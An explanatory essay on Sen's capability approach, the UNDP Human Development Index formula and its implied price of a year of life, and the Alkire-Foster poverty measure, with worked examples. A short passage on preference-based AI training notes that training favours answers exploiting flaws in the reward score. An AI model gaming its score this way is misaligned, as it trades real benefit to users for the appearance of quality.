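# Measuring Human Capabilities: Lessons for Judging and Designing AI's Benefit to People

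## What is the capability approach, and what does it reject?

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going and how fairly a society treats them. Its central claim is that a person's advantage lies in what they are really able to do and be, such as being able to eat enough, move around, read, and take part in community life. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a lecture at Stanford University in 1979 and developed it over the next two decades. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme has published national statistics that draw on it, and some AI researchers now use it to ask whether AI systems leave people better off.

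Before Sen, economists and political philosophers mostly judged advantage by resources, such as income, goods and legal rights, or by utility. Utility means pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or the preferences that a person's choices reveal. Sen thought both standards left out something important.

### Equality of what?

Most political theories favour equality of something, but they disagree about what. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) tested three answers by working out what each would give a disabled person when a society shares out a fixed amount of income.

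Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of utility. To reach it, they must equalise marginal utility, moving income around until an extra unit would add the same utility for everyone. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. The sum is then largest when the pleasure-wizard has more of the money. If utility grows with the square root of income, for instance, the disabled person ends up with a fifth of the income and a quarter of the other's utility, whereas an equal split would have given them half the other's utility. Sen accepted that a disabled person may well gain more than others from an extra unit of income, in which case utilitarians would favour them, but he objected that nothing guarantees this.

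Equalizing total utility avoids that result, because it would direct more income to the disabled person. But suppose that person's total utility is already as high as anyone's because they have a cheerful temperament, low expectations, or a religious faith that makes the disability seem a just penalty. Under this rule, they would have no claim to extra help, even though they still cannot move about.

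The third answer came from the American philosopher John Rawls, who measured advantage by "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person's plans are: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Sen granted that this approach has the merit of giving nothing extra to people with expensive tastes, such as those who need champagne to feel what others feel after a beer. But it also gives nothing extra to a disabled person who holds the same goods as everybody else. Rawls defended setting such hard cases aside, arguing that pity and anxiety can distract moral judgement. Sen replied that the problem extends well beyond hard cases, because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating goods as if they were advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person.

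Sen then combined the cases in one example, a disabled person who is content, turns money into utility inefficiently, and has the same goods as others. Anyone who still thinks society should help this person get around needs a reason that none of the three answers supplies. Sen's reason was that the person lacks a "basic capability", the ability to move about. He acknowledged that the argument rests on an intuition about the case, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks a contented person has no claim to help. He also kept his criticism separate from his own proposal, so the three answers could all be inadequate even if the proposal failed.

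### Wants that shrink to fit

In his book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen argued that contentment like the disabled person's is common among people who live in hardship. In a passage reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who "come to terms with their respective predicaments". Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that have adjusted to what a person can expect to get.

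In *Capabilities*, Saith (2001) describes a poor and undernourished woman who has taught herself to want only what seems realistic. If well-being is measured by happiness or fulfilled desire, she may rank above someone who is well fed and educated but restless. Saith, following Sen, says this ranking leaves out the woman's physical condition. It also leaves out her own considered view, since she would value a more comfortable life even though she no longer lets herself desire one.

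The second omission matters for the charge of paternalism. If the woman values the better life, a critic who discounts her expressed satisfaction is not overruling her. This reply fails if a person endorses her situation even on reflection. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that a theory of justice must make some claims independently of people's preferences, because unjust conditions have often shaped those preferences, and a standard that takes them as given favours the status quo. Judging by people's choices instead of their feelings does not remove the difficulty. As Saith notes, people sometimes choose out of obligation, so a choice need not show which option is best for the person making it.

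Sen counts being happy as one of the valuable things a person can be, so satisfaction still matters. In 1979 he rejected the view that utility is the only information that counts. A standard that also includes whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed already departs from that view.

### One bicycle, two owners

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used his usual example, a bicycle, to separate four things: the commodity (the bicycle), its characteristic (transport), the ability to move about in a certain way that it gives an owner who can ride it, and the pleasure that ability may bring. Sen identified the standard of living with the ability, because owning a bicycle does not determine what the owner can do, and pleasure depends on temperament as well as on movement.

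Suppose two people own identical bicycles, so their resources are equal in this respect. One is able-bodied and knows how to ride, and the other has a disability that rules out riding. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, in this case getting around by bicycle. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The able-bodied owner has this capability even on days spent at home, while the disabled owner lacks it.

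The difference between them comes from *conversion factors*, the conditions that affect how well a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts these into personal, social and environmental factors. Physical condition and having learned to ride are personal, whether custom allows women to cycle is social, and the state of the roads is environmental. An able-bodied woman in a town that forbids women to ride may therefore get as little mobility from her bicycle as the disabled owner does. The same reasoning distinguishes real opportunities from formal ones. A citizen who has the legal right to vote but no transport to a polling station 200 kilometres away lacks the capability to vote.

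Sen compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving to show why we should look beyond functionings, which are what people actually achieve. Both people are undernourished, but the one who is fasting could eat. A record of functionings alone would treat them as equally badly off.

Opportunities also have to be compatible with each other. The Stanford entry describes a poor single parent in a country with few social services who could take a job that pays for the family's food or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both. Listing the two opportunities separately makes the parent's situation look better than it is. The capability approach is therefore concerned with the *capability set*, which is all the combinations of functionings open to a person.

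Sen put this into symbols in 1985, and Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, go through the steps. Let *x* be the resources a person has, and *c*(*x*) the useful characteristics of those resources, such as nutrition or transport. Let *f* be one way of using them, out of the range *F* of ways that are feasible for that person. The result is a list, or vector, of functionings:

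*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

Let *X* contain every bundle of resources the person could obtain. The capability set is then

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }

The outcome *b* is what results from using resources *x* in the way *f*, and *Q* is the set of every *b* the person could reach. The function *c* is the same for everybody, so we can treat it as part of *f* without losing anything. Poverty limits *X*, a disability or a prohibition limits *F*, and either limit can shrink *Q*.

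Saith gives a simple example. Someone owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. If they ride, they use up energy and end up moderately nourished and mobile. If they stay put, they are well nourished and stationary. Their *Q* contains both of these combinations. For a person who has the same rice and bicycle but cannot ride, *Q* contains only the well-nourished, stationary one. If the first person chooses to stay at home, both people have the same *b*, and their situations differ only in *Q*.

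We can't tell from the notation alone which of two lives is better. Ranking lists of functionings also requires what Sen called a valuation function, a rule that turns each list into a single number. *Sen on well being* (2011), a commentary on the 1985 book, quotes the relevant passage. Comparing two people's whole sets is even harder, because neither set may contain the other. Sen had already called the weighting of capabilities a serious problem in 1979, and he expected the weights to vary between societies.

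### Two aims

Sen and Nussbaum worked together in the late 1980s, but they use the approach for different purposes, as Nussbaum (2011) explains in *Creating Capabilities*. Sen mainly wants economists and governments to compare the quality of people's lives by their capabilities, and he offers neither a fixed list nor a minimum level. Nussbaum wants a theory of basic justice. She starts from human dignity and derives ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She holds that every government must secure each of them for everyone up to a threshold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets that standard, though Nussbaum has suggested that Finland may be close.

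Nussbaum wants a list of capabilities because she thinks freedom alone is too vague a goal. Some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful, and some limit other people's freedoms. Sen thinks the people concerned should decide which capabilities matter through public discussion, and the dispute over lists and weights has continued. Sen and Nussbaum mostly agree that policy for adults should make it possible for them to be healthy and let them choose whether to live healthily.

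### Preference judgements in AI training

The dispute about preferences has a counterpart in the way developers train AI assistants. An assistant starts as a language model that predicts text. In a later stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers now often use another AI model in place of the human judge. They use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a judge would be to pick the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. They combine this with other signals, such as automatic tests of whether a program runs, but they rely heavily on the comparisons where no such test exists.

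Critics call this a preference-satisfaction standard, because an answer counts as better to the extent that judges prefer it. Sen's objections apply here. A student may prefer an essay the assistant writes for her to an explanation that would have taught her to write one, and a person with low expectations may be pleased with very little. Defenders can reply that judges often follow written guidelines about accuracy and harm, so their verdicts reflect more than what they like, and that preferences are at least good evidence of what benefits people. A non-preference objective would be a quantity that does not depend on whether anyone likes or chooses the outcome, such as whether the student can write an essay unaided a month later, or how many worthwhile options a user has after relying on the assistant for a year. Preferences could still be evidence of such a quantity without defining it,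 and a few researchers have built formal models of AI systems on Sen's set *Q* for this purpose.

### Describing, evaluating and setting targets

A number can describe a situation, support a judgement that things are better or worse, or serve as a target. A number that works well for one of these uses may work badly for another. Sen's *Poor, Relatively Speaking* gives an example. British researchers at the time commonly counted people as poor if their income fell below the scale for Supplementary Benefit, the state's payment to people on low incomes. Using that definition, the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Stephen Clark estimated that the number of poor people rose by about 59 per cent between 1961–63 and 1974–76.

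The figure is informative as a description of how the number of people with incomes below the official scale changed. Using it as an evaluation needs more care, because part of the increase came from governments raising the scale, which doubled in real terms between 1948 and 1975. As a target it would be perverse, because a government could reduce the number of poor people on paper by cutting the benefit and so lowering the poverty line. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, makes the general point that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A statistical office can publish a flawed index for years while its readers allow for the flaws. In AI training, however, the score is a target from the start, and the training procedure favours whatever raises it, including answers that exploit flaws in the score.

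## How does the Human Development Index work, and what trade-offs does it contain?

Sen offered no general formula for weighting capabilities, but the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published one since 1990. Its Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's health, education and income into a single number between 0 and 1. Any such formula determines how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. For twenty years UNDP did not discuss the trade-offs its formula implied, and when economists calculated them, some looked very odd.

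### A rival to national income

The HDI was the idea of Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister who started UNDP's Human Development Reports. He wanted politicians and journalists to stop relying on gross national product (GNP), then the usual measure of a country's income, which can grow while people's health and schooling get worse. Haq wanted to replace it with a single number that was just as simple, because he doubted that a thick volume of social statistics would displace GNP. He thought readers would admire the tables and go back to the one figure they could remember.

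Sen had known Haq since they were students at Cambridge, but he opposed the index at first because he did not see how one number could represent something as varied as what people are able to do and be. Haq agreed that the index would be as crude as national income, but argued that it would at least not ignore how people live. Sen changed his mind, helped design the index, and later defended it as a way to get people to look at the more detailed tables in the reports.

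The HDI records what a country's people have achieved on average. It doesn't measure their capability sets directly, but UNDP treats each component as a proxy for capabilities in that area of life.

### The formula, step by step

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) divide the calculation into two steps. The first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using a minimum and a maximum that UNDP calls goalposts.

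| Indicator | Dimension it stands for | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Health | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling | Education | 0 years | 18 years |
| Mean schooling | Education | 0 years | 15 years |
| Gross national income per head | Standard of living | $100 | $75,000 |

Expected years of schooling is the number of years that a child starting school now can expect to complete. Mean years of schooling is the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over have received. Gross national income is the total income of a country's residents, which UNDP converts into 2021 dollars and adjusts for price differences between countries.

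UNDP gives a reason for each goalpost. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure. The minimum for schooling is zero because societies can get by without formal education, and the maximum of 18 expected years is enough for a master's degree in most countries. The income minimum is very low because people in the poorest economies grow or make much of what they use, which official statistics miss. UNDP caps income at $75,000 so that anything above that level adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries were above the cap in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore.

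For health, and for each of the schooling indicators, the calculation is

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The education index is the ordinary average of the two schooling indices, so higher expected schooling for children can fully offset a shortfall in adults' schooling. UNDP thinks this is right because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are trying hard to get every child into school.

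For income, UNDP takes the natural logarithm of the actual value, the minimum and the maximum before applying the same calculation, because it assumes that an extra dollar expands people's capabilities less the more they already have. With these goalposts, every doubling of income adds about 0.105 to the income index, so a country that moves from $1,000 to $2,000 per person gains as much as one that moves from $20,000 to $40,000.

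In the second step, UNDP takes the geometric mean of the three dimension indices, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. If *H*, *E* and *I* are the indices for health, education and income, then

HDI = (*H* × *E* × *I*)^(1/3)

India is a good example because UNDP's latest figures put it exactly on the boundary between two of its categories. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) lists India's 2025 inputs as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 per person. The calculation below uses these inputs and the goalposts above.

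- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Expected schooling: 13 / 18 = 0.722
- Mean schooling: 7.3 / 15 = 0.487
- Education: (0.722 + 0.487) / 2 = 0.604
- Income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP's published value is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference. UNDP calls human development "high" from 0.700 and "very high" from 0.800, so a value one thousandth lower would have kept India in the medium group, where it had spent nearly two decades. India ranks 127th of 193 countries.

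### From adding to multiplying

Until 2010, UNDP used the arithmetic mean, adding the three indices and dividing by three. Under that rule, a loss of 0.1 in health and a gain of 0.1 in education cancel out, however bad the country's health already is. Economists call this perfect substitutability. Suppose one country scores 0.6 on all three dimensions, and another scores 0.9 for health, 0.8 for education and 0.1 for income. The arithmetic mean is 0.6 for both, but the geometric mean is 0.6 for the first country and 0.42 for the second.

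UNDP switched to the geometric mean to get rid of perfect substitutability, which critics had attacked for years. Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the change with the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic. He argued that such a country should care more about improving health than it did before. Under the arithmetic mean, an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount to the index before and after the epidemic. Under the geometric mean, it adds more afterward because life expectancy has fallen.

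Benin, UNDP's worked example, illustrates the effect. In 2023 it had a health index of 0.628, an education index of 0.396 and an HDI of 0.515. Raising the education index by 0.01 would raise its HDI by about 0.0043, while raising the health index by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.0027. Under the arithmetic mean, either improvement would have added 0.0033.

But multiplication also makes the credit for a gain in health depend on a country's income and schooling. If two countries have a life expectancy of 60, but one scores 0.8 on both education and income while the other scores 0.3 on both, an extra year of life expectancy raises the HDI of the better-off country by 0.006 and that of the poorer one by 0.003. The poorer country gets about half as much credit for the same gain. Rodríguez's epidemic is a reason for giving more weight to health where health is bad, but the geometric mean also gives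 less weight to health where income is low, which the epidemic gives no reason to do.

### The price of a year of life

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, who then ran the World Bank's research department, expressed the HDI's implicit trade-off between income and longevity in money. He asked how much extra income a country would need to keep its HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. Economists call this quantity a marginal rate of substitution.

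The derivation is short. Let *L* be life expectancy, *Y* income per head and *Y*min the minimum for income. The health index is (*L* − 20) divided by a constant. The income index is ln *Y* − ln *Y*min, which equals ln(*Y*/*Y*min), divided by another constant. If schooling stays the same, the HDI stays the same whenever the product

(*L* − 20) × ln(*Y*/*Y*min)

stays the same. For a small change d*L* in life expectancy and a small change d*Y* in income, this requires

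ln(*Y*/*Y*min) × d*L* + (*L* − 20) × d*Y*/*Y* = 0

Rearranging gives the income that makes up for each year lost:

−d*Y*/d*L* = *Y* × ln(*Y*/*Y*min) / (*L* − 20)

Schooling has dropped out, and so have both maximums. What remains is income, life expectancy and the two minimums. For India in 2025 the formula gives 10,332 × ln(103.32) / 52.5, or about $913 a head for one year of life expectancy, which is 8.8 per cent of income. (The formula is exact only for small changes. To offset the loss of a whole year, India would need about $974.)

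The same formula gives a very different result for Zimbabwe in the 2010 index. In Ravallion, in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?*, the country has a life expectancy of 47, so *L* − 20 is 27, and an income "very close" to the minimum. His published results imply an income of about $175 a head, some 8 per cent above the minimum then in force. The logarithm of 1.08 is a little under 0.08, and the price of a year comes out as

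175 × 0.079 / 27 ≈ $0.51

Ravallion calculated that the HDI implicitly valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at less than 0.3 per cent of the country's income per head. A policy that raised income by 52 cents a head and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's HDI. Liberia had the next lowest value, at $5.51. In the richest countries, a year of life was valued at about $9,000.

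Ravallion calculated that the price was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. The rest of the difference comes from the term ln(*Y*/*Y*min), which was nearly 80 times larger in the richest country because it was so close to zero in Zimbabwe, the poorest. Dividing by *L* − 20 reduces that ratio by only about half.

With the arithmetic mean, the same derivation gives a year of life a price of *Y* × ln(*Y*max/*Y*min) / (*L*max − 20), where *Y*max and *L*max are the maximums. With today's goalposts, that is 10.2 per cent of income in every country. Dividing the geometric price by the arithmetic one leaves *I*/*H*, the income index over the health index, so switching to the geometric mean lowered the price of a year of life wherever a country scored lower on income than on health. Ravallion found that the switch did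 so in all but eight of the 169 countries in the 2010 index, and that the new goalposts alone would not have caused such a large fall.

Ravallion also asked what Zimbabwe would have to do to escape last place. Its HDI was 0.14, and the next lowest, that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was 0.24. Zimbabwe could close the gap by improving health alone, schooling alone or income alone. It would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling (on a combined measure that then stood at 8.2), or $240 a head in income. Ravallion doubted that UNDP, which had spent twenty years arguing against judging development by growth, meant to tell Zimbabwe to neglect health and schooling.

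### Is it a price at all?

Rodríguez was answering two economists, William Easterly and Laura Freschi, who had taken up Ravallion's results and complained that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. He wrote that the HDI is "an index of capabilities," not a utility function or a social welfare function (a formula that ranks whole situations by how good they are for a society). Societies may care about things other than capabilities, so the index has no bearing on what a year of life is worth in itself.

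On his account, the figures compare how much income and health each contribute to capabilities. Income contributes a great deal when people lack food, shelter and clothing, but very little once they have them. A rich country therefore needs vastly more extra income than a poor one to match what a year of life adds. He argued that the ratio of 17,000 to 1 looks shocking only if it is read as comparing the values of people's lives. He added that his critics had offered no ethical principle of their own to replace UNDP's.

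In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion begins by pointing out an inconsistency in Rodríguez's position. Rodríguez had said that calculating the trade-offs was a mistake, yet he defended the new formula because the old one had the wrong trade-offs. How far one component can substitute for another is a question about trade-offs. For Ravallion, a trade-off is just the weight on one component divided by the weight on another, and anyone who uses a composite index needs to know it. The calculation is the same whether the index measures welfare or capabilities.

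I think Ravallion has the better of this exchange, though Rodríguez is right about one thing.

People use the HDI to judge whether human development has risen or fallen, and this trade-off determines the answer, even though $0.51 is not UNDP's estimate of what a year of a Zimbabwean's life is worth. The figure is no more believable as a statement about capabilities, because it would mean that an extra 52 cents of annual income adds more to what Zimbabweans can do and be than an extra year of life.

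Rodríguez's explanation is also incomplete because it covers only the weight on income. Ravallion pointed out that the weight on longevity had fallen too, most of all in poor countries. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy adds HDI / (3 × (*L* − 20)) to the index, where *L* is life expectancy in years. For Zimbabwe that is 0.14 / 81, or 0.0017. An arithmetic mean with today's goalposts would add 0.0051 in every country, three times the figure for Zimbabwe.

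Ravallion also thought the income minimum was too high. If it had been $100, as it is now, the implied price of an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have been $3.63 instead of $0.51 (leaving aside the change in the value of the dollar). Only the minimum differs between the two calculations, so the sevenfold change is hard to read as a finding about what income does for people's capabilities.

In their assessments of Africa, Rodríguez and Ravallion were partly measuring different things. Rodríguez compared the region's average HDI with the world's. It was 62.3 per cent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one, a difference he considered minor. Ravallion looked at how far each country's score was revised downward. The revisions were largest for countries with low scores, many of which are in sub-Saharan Africa.

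### Ravallion's alternative

Ravallion agreed that perfect substitutability was a flaw. He objected to the cure, and preferred an index that the Indian economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003. It raises each component to a power *r* between 0 and 1 before averaging:

(*H*^*r* + *E*^*r* + *I*^*r*) / 3

When *r* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. When *r* is smaller, a gain counts for more where the component is low, which is what Rodríguez wanted for the country with the epidemic. Because the formula adds the components instead of multiplying them, the credit for an extra year of life no longer depends on income or schooling. Ravallion's version also drops the logarithm and treats income like the other components.

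The table gives the price of a year of life under all three formulas. The calculations use today's goalposts and, for Chakravarty's index, an *r* of one half. The first row uses Zimbabwe's figures from the 2010 index, and the last row represents an imaginary country at the income maximum with a life expectancy of 83.

| Country | Income per head | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Chakravarty index |
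|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2010 index | $175 | $18 | $3.63 | $57 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | $388 | $339 | $324 |
| India, 2025 | $10,332 | $1,052 | $913 | $474 |
| Imaginary rich country | $75,000 | $7,639 | $7,881 | $1,170 |

Chakravarty's index puts the price of a year of life in the rich country at about 20 times the price in Zimbabwe, compared with more than 2,000 times under the geometric mean. As a share of income, though, a year is worth more in Zimbabwe, at about a third of a person's income compared with under 2 per cent in the rich country. Some readers will find this more acceptable than the HDI's trade-off, since it stops a very poor country from raising its score with a few cents of extra income. Others will side with Rodríguez, who complained that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping the special treatment of income. If a dollar does much more for a poor person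 than for a rich one, a poor country should need fewer dollars to make up for a lost year, and the remaining disagreement is about how many fewer.

Every index that combines income with life expectancy implies some price for a year of life, so no formula avoids the problem. UNDP could have chosen the price first and then looked for a formula to match. Ravallion suspected that it had instead chosen the formula for its general properties and never checked the prices it implied.

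### Later revisions and the latest result

UNDP has kept the geometric mean of the three dimensions but changed other parts of the index. Lowering the income minimum affected the trade-offs most, because it moved the poorest countries away from the point where the logarithm reaches zero. In Benin, India and Nepal, a year of life now counts as much in the index as between 7 and 9 per cent of income. UNDP also went back to an arithmetic mean for the two schooling indicators, which the 2010 formula had multiplied. Since 2014 it has used fixed boundaries for its four categories of countries, so a country can move up a category without pushing another one down.

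The HDI doesn't count income above $75,000 per person, so in a country above that ceiling, no amount of extra income can make up for even a small fall in life expectancy. Just below the ceiling, about $7,900 more per person is enough to make up for a one-year fall.

According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. Under the HDI formula, a country with India's figures would gain 0.001 from about 2 per cent more income or about twelve more weeks of life expectancy.

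UNDP also projects that, at the current pace, the world will reach the "very high" level around 2060, about 30 years later than it had earlier expected. The 2060 date deserves some caution. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, by the Indian politician Kamlesh Bhagatkar (2026), gives the global values from UNDP's tables as 0.763 for 2024 and 0.764 for 2025. At 0.001 a year, the remaining 0.036 would take 36 years, which roughly matches UNDP's projection. But a rise that rounds to 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which would put the date anywhere from about 2049 to 2097. UNDP also revises its past figures. Last year it put India's HDI for 2023 at 0.685, and it now puts it at 0.692. The slowdown itself looks more certain than the date, because even a rise of 0.0015 would be less than a third of the earlier pace.

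### Adjusting for inequality

All of these numbers are national averages, and a country can have a respectable average while many of its people die young or never go to school. For this reason, UNDP has also published an inequality-adjusted HDI since 2010, which reduces each dimension index according to how unequally people share in that dimension. The reduction uses a measure devised by the British economist Anthony Atkinson, *A* = 1 − *g*/*μ*, where *μ* is the ordinary average across people and *g* is the geometric mean. If two people have incomes of 1 and 4, *μ* is 2.5, *g* is 2, and *A* is 0.2, so the income index falls by a fifth. If both have 2.5, *A* is zero and the index doesn't change. UNDP multiplies each dimension index by 1 − *A* and takes the geometric mean of the results. In Nepal in 2023, the reductions were 15 per cent for health, 40 per cent for education and 32 per cent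 for income, which lowered the HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. The same adjustment lowers India's 2025 value by 30 per cent, to about 0.49.

The inequality adjustment treats each dimension separately, which UNDP names as its main disadvantage. In one country, a tenth of the people might be very poor, another tenth might have no schooling, and another tenth might die young. In a second country, the same tenth might suffer all three. The inequality-adjusted HDI can be identical for both. Telling them apart requires data on all three dimensions for the same people from a single survey, which UNDP doesn't have for many countries.

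## How does the Alkire-Foster method count who is poor?

Unlike the HDI, the Alkire-Foster method uses a single survey that covers several parts of the same people's lives. An analyst counts each person's deprivations, classifies people with enough of them as poor, and only then calculates a figure for the whole population. Sabina Alkire, director of the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI) at the University of Oxford, developed the method with James Foster, an economist at George Washington University. UNDP and OPHI have used it since 2010 to produce the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, or global MPI.

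### Why averages miss overlap

The inequality-adjusted HDI cannot distinguish a country where the same people suffer every deprivation from one where different people suffer each. Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert (2025) point out in *Multidimensional Poverty* that the same is true of any index built from separate averages. Once a statistical office has averaged schooling and access to water separately across the population, no formula for combining the averages can recover whether the same people lack both.

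A single deprivation may not be a sign of poverty. A rich shopkeeper, for example, may have left school at ten. In *Understandings and Misunderstandings*, Alkire and Foster treat poverty as being deprived in several ways at once, which an analyst can detect only by looking at each person's deprivations together.

The Alkire-Foster method needs every indicator to come from the same survey. Most surveys that cover health in poor countries don't measure income, so the global MPI leaves income out. Decerf and colleagues propose combining separate surveys and assuming how far income poverty and non-income poverty overlap. They tried this on data from six countries where one survey covered both, and it ranked places more accurately than either kind of data alone. But their benchmark counted people as poor if they were poor by either standard, so a measure without income was always likely to do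 worse.

### Two kinds of cutoff

*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) uses a cutoff for each indicator to decide whether a person is deprived in it, and a separate cutoff to decide whether the person is poor.

Let *x*ij be person *i*'s level in indicator *j*, such as years of schooling, and let *z*j be the *deprivation cutoff* for that indicator. The analyst gives the person a 1 if *x*ij is below *z*j and a 0 otherwise. Call this mark *g*ij. Each indicator has a weight *w*j, and the weights add up to 1. The person's deprivation score is the weighted sum of the marks:

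*c*i = *w*1 *g*i1 + *w*2 *g*i2 + … + *w*d *g*id

where *d* is the number of indicators. A score of 0 means no deprivations, and a score of 1 means deprivation in everything. The person is poor if *c*i is at least *k*, the *poverty cutoff*.

Many earlier measures used what economists call the union approach, which counts people as poor if they have any deprivation. With a long list of indicators, it can class most of a population as poor. The intersection approach counts only people who are deprived in everything, so it leaves out someone who is healthy but lacks schooling, water, food and shelter. Setting *k* between these extremes avoids both results. Researchers had already done this in particular studies. In a 1985 book on Britain, for example, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley counted people as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations. Alkire and Foster turned the practice into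 a general method and worked out its mathematical properties.

The Alkire-Foster method applies the deprivation cutoffs before adding anything up, so income above its cutoff cannot make up for a deprivation in schooling. In the HDI, by contrast, a higher income can offset a shorter life. The method still allows trade-offs between deprivations. If two indicators have equal weights, a person who becomes deprived in one and stops being deprived in the other has the same score as before.

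### Four people, four indicators

*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with an imaginary society of four people. The names below are added for convenience. The deprivation cutoffs are an income of 500, five years of schooling, adequate nourishment and improved sanitation.

| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Undernourished? | Improved sanitation? |
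|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 700 | 14 | No | Yes |
| Jomo | 300 | 13 | No | No |
| Kiran | 400 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Leila | 800 | 1 | No | Yes |

Each indicator is coded 1 if a person is deprived in it and 0 if not. Each has a weight of 0.25, and a person's score is the sum of the weighted values. The poverty cutoff, *k*, is 0.5, so a person needs at least two deprivations to count as poor.

| Person | Income | Schooling | Nutrition | Sanitation | Score | Poor? | Score after censoring |
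|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Jomo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Kiran | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Leila | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | No | 0 |

The last column shows the result of what Alkire and Foster call censoring. Leila has only one year of schooling, but she isn't poor by this definition, so the analyst doesn't count her deprivation. Analysts do this because a measure of poverty should depend only on the lives of poor people.

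The method then summarizes poverty in the society with three numbers. The *headcount ratio H* is the share of people who are poor. The *intensity A* is the average score among the poor. The *adjusted headcount ratio M0* is H times A.

- *H* = 2 / 4 = 0.5
- *A* = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
- *M0* = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

If *q* of the *n* people are poor, *H* is *q*/*n* and *A* is the sum of the censored scores divided by *q*. Multiplying *H* by *A* cancels *q*, so *M0* is also the average of the censored scores over everyone, which here is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. With equal weights, *M0* is the share of all possible deprivations that poor people experience. Four people and four indicators make 16 possible deprivations, and poor people have six of them, so the share is 6/16 = 0.375.

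### What moves the numbers

The headcount ratio is the easiest of the three to understand, but it can stay the same while poor people's lives get worse. Each case in the table is the same starting society with one change.

| Change | *H* | *A* | *M0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Jomo becomes undernourished | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.438 |
| Ines loses her sanitation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
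| Leila loses her sanitation | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Jomo gains sanitation | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Kiran gains sanitation | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.313 |

When Jomo becomes undernourished, he goes from two deprivations to three. *H* doesn't change, because he was already poor, but *A* and *M0* both rise. Alkire and Foster call this property dimensional monotonicity, and it is their main reason for preferring *M0* to *H*.

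Ines's loss doesn't change any of the numbers, since one deprivation doesn't make her poor. The same loss makes Leila poor, and *M0* rises by 0.125, twice as much as it did for Jomo, because her missing schooling now counts as well. *A* falls even though nobody is better off, because Leila has fewer deprivations than the average poor person. *A* can therefore mislead anyone who reads it without *H*.

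The last two rows matter to a government that can afford only one toilet. If it wants only to lower *H*, it should give the toilet to Jomo, who would then stop being poor, because giving it to Kiran would leave *H* unchanged. *M0* falls if Kiran, who is deprived in everything, gets the toilet. But it falls twice as much if Jomo gets it, because once he is below *k* his low income is no longer counted either. Replacing *H* with *M0* therefore weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to help people just inside the poverty line.

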